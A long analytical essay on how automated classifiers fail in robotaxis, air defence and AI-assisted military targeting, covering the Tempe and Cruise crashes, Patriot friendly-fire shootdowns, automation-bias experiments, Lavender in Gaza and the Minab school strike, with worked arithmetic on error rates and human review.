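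This makes Tempe an awkward example of distribution shift, though writers often use it as one. The investigators did not establish what the classifier's training data contained, so their report doesn't show whether a woman pushing a bicycle at night was unlike the examples in it. The engineers' rules certainly did not provide for her. Yet it was not extraordinary for a pedestrian to be there. Crossing was forbidden, but the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and a later count found 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road (a concert nearby probably raised the number). After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to brake as hard as permitted when it can't avoid a collision.

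### Cruise and the school buses

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore moved to clear the lane, which is a sensible safety measure after a minor bump on the side but was wrong for this collision. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not use them to work out where she was. A human driver who had just hit someone and lost sight of them would almost certainly have stayed put.

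California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how the software responds after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American operator, has had a less dramatic failure that affected far more cars. Over a few months in late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The district kept reporting violations after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software again.

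It isn't clear that these cars misclassified anything. In the Atlanta incident that prompted a federal investigation, the taxi stopped and then drove round the bus, which suggests that the software recognised the bus but got the waiting time wrong. Either way, it was a common-mode error, meaning that every Waymo with the faulty software was liable to make the same mistake at the same kind of stop. One working update can also correct a shared fault in the whole fleet, but the Austin district reported more illegal passes after the December recall, including one in January 2026 that federal accident investigators examined.

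### Shift caused by an opponent

An enemy, unlike the weather, may study a classifier to find out where it fails. The classifier's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is then a poor predictor of how it will perform, and the relevant measure is its accuracy on the inputs the enemy chooses.

Camouflage, the oldest way to avoid being targeted, still works. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, but it is more credible because it runs against his commercial interest. He thinks the technology suits large offensives, in which vehicles move in the open. His firm leaves the final decision to an operator.

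Camouflage mainly causes false negatives. Deception that causes false positives is more dangerous for bystanders, and researchers have shown that it is possible with objects people would still recognise easily. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2018) describes a toy turtle with an altered surface pattern. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of photographs from varied angles and a turtle in only 2%. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018), researchers put markings on a real stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a different sign of their choosing in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

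Both teams knew the inner workings of the classifier they were attacking, which an enemy usually wouldn't, and both classifiers are old. A vehicle with several kinds of sensor is also harder to fool than a program that classifies a single image. The experiments show that high accuracy on natural images doesn't guarantee accuracy on images designed to fool the classifier. They don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a working weapon, and armies that have tested this are unlikely to publish the results.

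A decoy can fool even a classifier that makes the best possible use of its images, because a good inflatable tank looks like a real one. Better training on the same kind of image won't help much, but a second sensor that detects heat or metal might.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The obvious remedy is a program that detects when an input is unlike the training data and withholds the answer. Hodge and colleagues divide such detectors into filters, which are part of the classifier, and wrappers, which are separate programs around it. A wrapper can assess the input independently, but it requires more computing.

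The simplest filter flags an input if the classifier's highest score is low. It would not have helped the Air Force, whose program gave high scores to the unfamiliar images. Other methods measure the distance between the new input and the nearest training examples. Others train a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, then flag any input it rebuilds badly.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work less well when those inputs resemble the training data. On OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark updated to version 1.5 in 2023, one of the stronger methods ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one about 96% of the time when the two were plainly different, as with close-ups of textures. When the unfamiliar images resembled the classes in the training data, the figure fell to about 78%, where guessing would score 50%. These similar images matter more on a battlefield, where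 a classifier of military trucks could mistake an ambulance for one.

The York review also reports a comparison of 20 detection methods by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. Wrong labels in the training data reduced the methods' performance in ways that were hard to predict, and many methods could not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the classifier had misclassified. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may therefore miss errors on familiar-looking pictures, and it cannot detect pure concept shift, because the white pickup trucks look the same as before.

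False alarms also limit these detectors. Suppose one flags 95% of unfamiliar images and only 5% of familiar ones, which would be excellent by the standards above. A car that checks ten images a second would get a false flag every two seconds on average during an ordinary drive, and it can't brake for all of them. Designers can require several flags in a row, but this delays the response, and the detector tends to make the same error on successive frames of a scene.

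A sequence of images can provide information that single images don't, but Hodge and colleagues observe that most of the techniques they describe take no account of time. In Tempe, the changing classifications were a warning. If software classifies an object as a vehicle, then unknown, then a vehicle, then a bicycle within three seconds, it has failed to identify the object, whatever score it gives in any one frame. The car could have been programmed to slow down for such objects without any new kind of AI.

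### Declining to answer

A detector is useful only if the system can respond safely when the detector raises a flag. The cost rule for thresholds can also cover abstaining, which may mean waiting or handing the decision to a person, at a cost of C_A. Abstaining has the lowest expected cost when C_A is less than both (1 − p) × C_FP, the expected cost of acting, and p × C_FN, the expected cost of doing nothing. If each error costs 100 and abstaining costs 20, the system should abstain when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

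This again depends on p being accurate. With those penalties, the Air Force's program would have acted on its reported 90%, but the true figure was about 25%, which is in the range where it should have abstained.

The harm that abstaining can cause also varies widely. A hospital program can send an odd X-ray to a radiologist with only a few minutes' delay. A missile battery can safely hold its fire unless the aircraft is a real attacker twenty seconds away. A moving car may have no safe option, since stopping in a fast lane is dangerous and pulling over injured the woman in San Francisco. During its one-second delay, Uber's system in effect abstained and left the problem to a person without telling her.

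### Limiting conditions and testing again

Engineers can also restrict a system to a permitted set of conditions, called its operational design domain, to keep it away from conditions it can't handle. Uber allowed its software to drive only on routes it had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and never in heavy rain or snow. Herzberg's death happened within all of those limits. Limits on roads and weather don't control who walks onto the road, and the domain always contains rare cases that the training data missed.

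Some American officials described a military version to Manson. They argued that once a war at sea has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave, everything within a marked area counts as hostile, so a classifier that can detect only that something is there would be good enough. In effect, this raises the base rate of hostile targets until the classifier's mistakes hardly matter. It could work in an empty stretch of ocean, but it fails if a fishing boat has no radio or a ferry is late. Nobody should apply it to a city, where the civilians can't all leave.

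Testing in the field is less glamorous but probably does more good. The Air Force needed perhaps 20 labelled images from the new sensor to tell a program that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 25% of the time, since the first would get about 18 right and the second about 5. Samples this small can reveal large failures but can't reliably detect rare ones. The images also need correct labels, which are easy to establish on a test range and hard to establish behind enemy lines. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has introduced formal evaluation criteria and accredited two image-analysis models, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation is useful if it specifies the test conditions and lapses when they change, because passing a test over Afghanistan would not have shown that a model worked in the Philippines.

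### What the robotaxi record is worth

Robotaxis are the best evidence that engineers can keep errors of this kind rare. In a study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared the company's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers work for Waymo, and the 85% figure is based on a handful of crashes. But a reduction that large would remain even if the comparison were off by a fair amount, and the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

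Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human driving over the same distance would produce less than one death on average. If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. Waymo would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Crashes with injuries are much more common, so there is already enough data to compare those rates.

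Waymo achieved this with cars that drive in mapped cities and can usually slow down when something looks odd. The cars also film nearly everything, so the company learns about most of its mistakes within a day. When a car crashes or illegally passes a bus, the error is clear without an analyst's judgment. Even under these conditions, the software illegally passed school buses, a mistake drivers learn to avoid before their first driving test, and outsiders had to count the violations using cameras on the buses.

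Few of those conditions hold in war. A targeting program has no equivalent of the robotaxis' 56.7 million ordinary miles, enemies deliberately change their appearance, and after a strike there may be nobody able or willing to find out who was in the building. The robotaxi record is a reason to expect systems to perform well when they fail often in small, visible ways and get corrected. It provides very little evidence about systems whose important cases almost never occur, such as the Soviet satellites that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983.

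## Why human review fails to catch the error

In most of the systems described so far, a person had a chance to stop the machine's mistake before it did harm. Officials often present this review as the main safeguard, but its value depends on how many false alarms the reviewer rejects. One way to estimate it is to treat the reviewer as a second classifier with their own error rates.

### The reviewer's error rate

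The program that screened 10 million people flagged 99 real threats and about 10,000 harmless people. Suppose reviewers check every alarm and the government acts on the ones they approve. The government would act against about 1,000 harmless people if reviewers wrongly approved 10% of the false alarms, and about 9,000 if they wrongly approved 90%. In either case, it could truthfully claim that a person approved every decision.

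Reviewers also reject some real threats. Review multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by the share of real threats reviewers confirm, divided by the share of false alarms they confirm. Careful reviewers who confirm 95% of real threats and 10% of false alarms multiply the odds by 9.5, which raises precision, the share of alarms that are right, from about 1% to about 9%. Careless reviewers who confirm 99% of real threats and 90% of false alarms multiply the odds by only 1.1, which leaves precision at about 1.1%.

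The ratio h/f depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. If the screen shows only a red symbol, all the flagged cases look the same, so the reviewer will pass about the same share of false alarms as of real threats. The ratio is then 1, and the review adds no precision. Rejecting half the alarms at random, for example, would also reject half the real threats. Showing the score helps only as much as raising the threshold, which the designers could have done themselves. To do better than the machine, a reviewer needs information it did not use, or has to read the same information better, as the staff in Baltimore County did when they looked at the picture of a Doritos packet.

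### The Tornado

Air defence has some of the best-documented failures of this kind. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

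The computer made the first mistake when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's signal. Patriot recognises these missiles by written criteria such as flight path. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it began its descent towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

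A working transponder would have prevented the error. A military aircraft's transponder is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF) and replies to signals with a code. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signals during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

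The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to act. Their screen showed an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and fired, which their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

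The crew checked the computer's answer by looking for an IFF reply, but the computer had already classified the track as a missile partly because there was no reply. A failed power supply caused the silence both times, so the check wrongly seemed to confirm the computer's answer. McCarthy's MIT safety analysis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), concludes that the battery depended on a single means of identification, and that such a system needs another for when the first fails. The RAF inquiry similarly judged that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

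### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human step before firing. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

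On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that the system classed as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, there was no missile, and it found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

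Patriot is usually said to have mistaken the jet for a missile, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes it that way too. In Hawley's later and fuller account, the system mistook interference for a missile, and the jet was in the wrong place. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. The officer had the power to prevent the shot, but he didn't understand what his order would do, and a human check can't work without that understanding.

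### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. Measured against sorties instead of engagements, the error rate was one aircraft shot down for every 20,500.

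The false-positive rate was only about 0.005% per sortie, yet precision was only 82%, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. There were so few engagements that the true share of engagements that were mistakes could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It blamed the shootdowns partly on the encrypted IFF, which had also performed badly in exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever committed to fixing it. It also found that air-defence systems could not reliably share and match their tracks. The board criticised Patriot for operating largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

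Hawley traces the problem further back. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Operational tests showed that it sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. Success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged the Army to trust the automatic mode. Crews practised routines, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Army investigators concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

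In 2004 Hawley's team also recommended that people make the final decision to fire, and that the Army train them better. By 2017 he was less hopeful that human supervision could work. People are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and intervening correctly when it is wrong. He reported that the Army had since added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system, but had not lengthened training much. Similar mistakes, he reported, still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

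Hawley's later view is more convincing than the board's recommendation alone. More control would have changed little for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they already had the final decision. They lacked a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first.

### Mistakes that people make themselves

People can also make errors when the machine is right, so distrusting it is not always the answer. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's investigators later found from the ship's recorded data that the plane had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Yet members of the crew told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending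 and speeding up towards them. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, he fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard.

The investigators blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to make the data fit the attack they expected. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still aimed at the airport. The display made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitudes on a smaller screen.

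The crew that shot down the airliner would probably have spared it if they had trusted their computer more. Telling them to be sceptical of automation would therefore have made things worse, even though more scepticism would probably have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a quick way to test a specific belief about the aircraft they were tracking.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters in Kuwait in 2026 also seems to have been due to human error, though the evidence is thinner. The jets went down on 2 March, the third day of the American war against Iran, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down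 all three. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* relays the Journal's account that a single pilot launched three missiles. TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm the story, which came from three people familiar with initial reports, but thought the damage to one jet fitted an attack from the air.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot called the suspected shootdown "perplexing". A pilot in that position should first send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and, if there is no friendly reply, check the aircraft visually. Even an aircraft with its transponder off would have to show hostile intent before anyone attacked it. But Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American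 soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem* reported that investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether the two sides could communicate. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that more than six months after the shootdown, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. By then, the United States had lost one other F-15E in the campaign, to Iran. A faulty signal or a wrong radar track may yet turn out to have contributed to the misidentification, but nobody has publicly shown that an automated classifier did.

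### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how much a machine's advice changes what people decide, but accidents can't, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the advice.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of 80 students who monitored a simulated flight. All had accurate gauges, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right, which they were supposed to back up when it failed. When the aid didn't announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

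In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied the problem in a military context. Across two experiments, a total of 558 people saw brief images of targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian ally, and then heard a robot agree or disagree before they made a final choice. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

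Experts resist bad advice better than novices do, but it still often misleads them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

In the largest test in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.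 How hard the task was and how the system was described also affected how often people changed their answers. A short introductory course on AI could therefore conceivably make an operator more likely to trust it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and the results may not apply to air-defence crews, who have training and much more at stake.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that training in AI doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a chatbot on six medical cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct.

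In *Bias in the Loop*, also from 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. When participants had to correct any error they flagged, they became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This matters for review design because most real systems also make rejecting a suggestion more work than approving it, requiring a form instead of one click.

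Most of these researchers planted errors in a large share of cases, and the participants risked nothing if they got one wrong. Higher stakes may make real operators more careful, but they may also see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, which makes it harder to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

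### Reviews that stop errors

The Tornado inquiry suggests that independent evidence would help most. A second radar or a headquarters with a list of returning flights can contradict the first classification. A second look at the same screen usually can't. The reviewer's own judgment is also independent evidence, but only if the machine's answer hasn't already influenced it. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still abandoned it when the robot's answer was different. A better procedure would record the reviewer's first answer and allow firing only if it matches the machine's. If those participants misjudged 30% of civilians at first, this rule would let through about 30% of the machine's false alarms, regardless of how much its answers swayed them afterward.

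More time for review helps if new evidence arrives before the decision. The Tornado was about to change course, so even a short delay would probably have corrected the error. Reviews of Lavender's nominations in Gaza reportedly took seconds, which left little time for new evidence to arrive.

The number of errors that get past a reviewer also depends on what the system does when the reviewer does nothing. Patriot holds its fire by default in manual mode and fires by default in automatic mode. Suppose an operator catches 90% of false alarms when paying attention, but is distracted 30% of the time. If the system holds fire by default, false alarms get through only when the operator is attentive and wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7% of them. If it fires by default, the 30% that occur while the operator is distracted get through as well, for a total of 37%, about five times as many. Michigan and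 Australia used the more dangerous default when they treated a claimant's silence as grounds for a debt or a fraud finding. However, a system that holds fire by default also fails to respond to the 30% of real attacks that occur while the operator is distracted.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse and colleagues who will speak up. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet was identified aboard the ship as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable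 nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident, according to Task & Purpose. They also cited too little joint training with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to a Navy statement quoted by Janes, meaning that people who might have stopped the captain did not press him hard enough. Even when the rules allow reviewers to refuse, very few will do so if their organisation punishes missed threats and ignores needless attacks.

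Human review is not much use as a safeguard unless somebody measures how often reviewers are wrong. Airport-security agencies already measure missed threats by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. A targeting unit or a benefits agency could similarly mix known false alarms into its review queue, provided that it never acted on them. If reviewers approve 10 out of 100 known false alarms, their true error rate on false alarms is probably between 5% and 18%. That estimate is rough, but it is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who approves 10% of false alarms from one who approves 90%. Nobody can make that distinction from a claim of "human oversight" alone.

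### When there is no time to ask

A ballistic missile may leave too little time for human review, and when many missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that some situations require a highly automatic defence.

We can use the cost rule to work out when review does more harm than good. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, s the share of false alarms that review stops, and m the share of real attacks that get through because review delays the response or wrongly rejects the alarm. Review prevents an expected harm of (1 − p) × s × C_FP and causes an expected harm of p × m × C_FN. It is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm than it causes.

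Suppose that p, the share of alarms that are real, is Patriot's 82%, and that review would stop 90% of the false alarms but let half the real missiles through. If a missile kills 30 people in a camp and a mistaken shot kills an aircrew of two, review would save 0.18 × 0.9 × 2, or about 0.3 lives per alarm, and lose 0.82 × 0.5 × 30, or about 12, so the battery should fire automatically. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, as might happen with aircraft in a busy sky, review would save 1.8 lives per alarm and lose 0.015. The case for review is even stronger when airliners are nearby, because a mistaken shot could kill many more people.

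The same battery can reasonably have an automatic mode for ballistic missiles and a manual one for aircraft. But this protects aircraft only if the computer classifies each track correctly and the missiles it reports exist. The computer misclassified the Tornado, and the missile it reported on the night a battery fired at the F/A-18's position did not exist.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that the warning time for a ballistic missile is often too short to obtain permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to intercept.

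A less drastic option is to let the battery fire automatically only when a second sensor has detected the same missile, and only outside corridors reserved for returning aircraft. Computers can compare two tracks far faster than people can, and interference that affects one radar may not affect another. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors in 2005, but found that American air defences were still far from being able to match their tracks reliably.

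## AI-assisted military targeting

Armies attacked the wrong people and buildings long before they had AI. Finding out whether AI has made such mistakes more or less common requires knowing how often people made them without it, and no army has published a reliable figure.

### The human baseline

Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian-harm incidents he examined in Afghanistan. In most of the others, forces hit their intended target but also harmed bystanders.

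That half is a share of harmful incidents, not an error rate. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, 40 of them harm civilians, and 20 of those 40 hit a misidentified target. Misidentification accounts for half the incidents but only 2% of the strikes. If 400 strikes had harmed civilians and 200 of those had hit misidentified targets, the share would still be half, but the error rate would be 20%. Lewis's figure is therefore not directly comparable with a program's accuracy. It does suggest that even perfect identification would have prevented only about half of those incidents.

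People can make these mistakes even with plenty of time and good cameras. In August 2021, American analysts watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours and concluded that the water containers its driver was loading were explosives. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review attributed the mistake to poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief.

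Old records can mislead people just as badly. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had worked out the wrong location for a nearby Yugoslav arms agency. Officers checked the target against databases of protected sites, but these still listed the address the embassy had left several years earlier.

Official casualty counts are a poor measure of targeting errors, with or without AI, because an air force that counts only the deaths it has confirmed will conclude that it rarely makes mistakes. Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian casualties, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five.

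### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used to find militants in Gaza. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

They described a classifier trained on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features those people shared, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or often changing phones, and gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the threshold above which a person counted as a militant, and lowering it increased the number of people marked. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

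According to the same officers, an intelligence officer might spend about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A second program sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there at night. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

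The two accounts agree that a computer system brought together intelligence about individuals, but differ on whether it scored people and whether officers relied on the result. A 2023 lecture by a senior data scientist from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, supports +972's account. He described a program that took a list of known militants and searched for similar people, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. This makes a flat denial that such tools exist hard to accept, but it doesn't establish how officers used Lavender two years later. The only public evidence about that is six anonymous accounts and the military's contradiction of them.

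### What a 10% error would mean

The officers told +972 that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The remaining 10% is a share of the people marked, so Lavender's precision was about 90%. A 10% false-positive rate would mean that Lavender had marked a tenth of the people who belonged to no armed group. Gaza had at least half a million such adult men, and a tenth of them would be at least 50,000, more than the total number of people marked.

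If a tenth of Lavender's 37,000 markings were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. That number is uncertain because the error rate comes from a sample. For example, if the army checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true number is probably between about 2,600 and 5,100.

The real figure could be higher. Officers reportedly changed the threshold, and lowering it after the check would have reduced precision. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a looser category than "combatant", because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. One officer told +972 that the training data had included civil-defence workers. If so, the developers' labels mixed civilians with combatants, and a check against similarly loose labels would have missed the error. But 3,700 is not a death toll, because outsiders don't know how many of the people Lavender marked were then attacked by Israel.

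A 20-second review could have corrected very few of these errors. At that speed, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that the target is a man would catch the error if a militant had given his old phone to his sister, but it can't distinguish a militant from a policeman. If 300 of the 3,700 people wrongly listed were women, the check would raise precision from 90% to 90.7%.

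Misidentification probably explains only a small part of the deaths in strikes on suspected militants' homes. Suppose an air force bombs 100 homes, each containing five civilians and a relative of theirs whom a system has marked as a militant, and that ten of the marked men are not militants. The bombs kill 510 civilians. A perfect classifier would have spared the 60 people in the ten wrongly chosen homes. The other 450 would still have died, because the air force was willing to bomb militants at home with their families.

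It is also unclear whether Lavender was less accurate than the officers it replaced, since the army has published no similar check of targets that people chose by hand. Lavender more clearly increased the number of targets. According to +972's sources, the army had previously reserved such strikes for senior commanders, and officers investigated each commander individually. They could not have investigated 37,000 people that way during the first weeks of a war.

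### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in the south-east of the country. American investigators think US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and most of the public information comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

The mistake began years earlier. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility on a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building later became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached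 the commanders.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people to type in updates. Analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The New York Times reported that the analysts' images were seven years old. A replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, had pointed out long-standing faults.

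People still had chances to find the error shortly before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that a fixed site like this one would normally come from a list built over decades by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers would recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for an image-recognition program to compare old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

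Specialists can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional procedure called target vetting. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day. Officials have reportedly said that commanders ignored warnings to recheck old targets, and that staff expected the Maven Smart System, the platform they used to plan strikes, to flag stale data. If so, staff treated the absence of a flag as evidence that an entry was current. Experiments on automation bias mostly test a different error, which is following bad advice from a machine.

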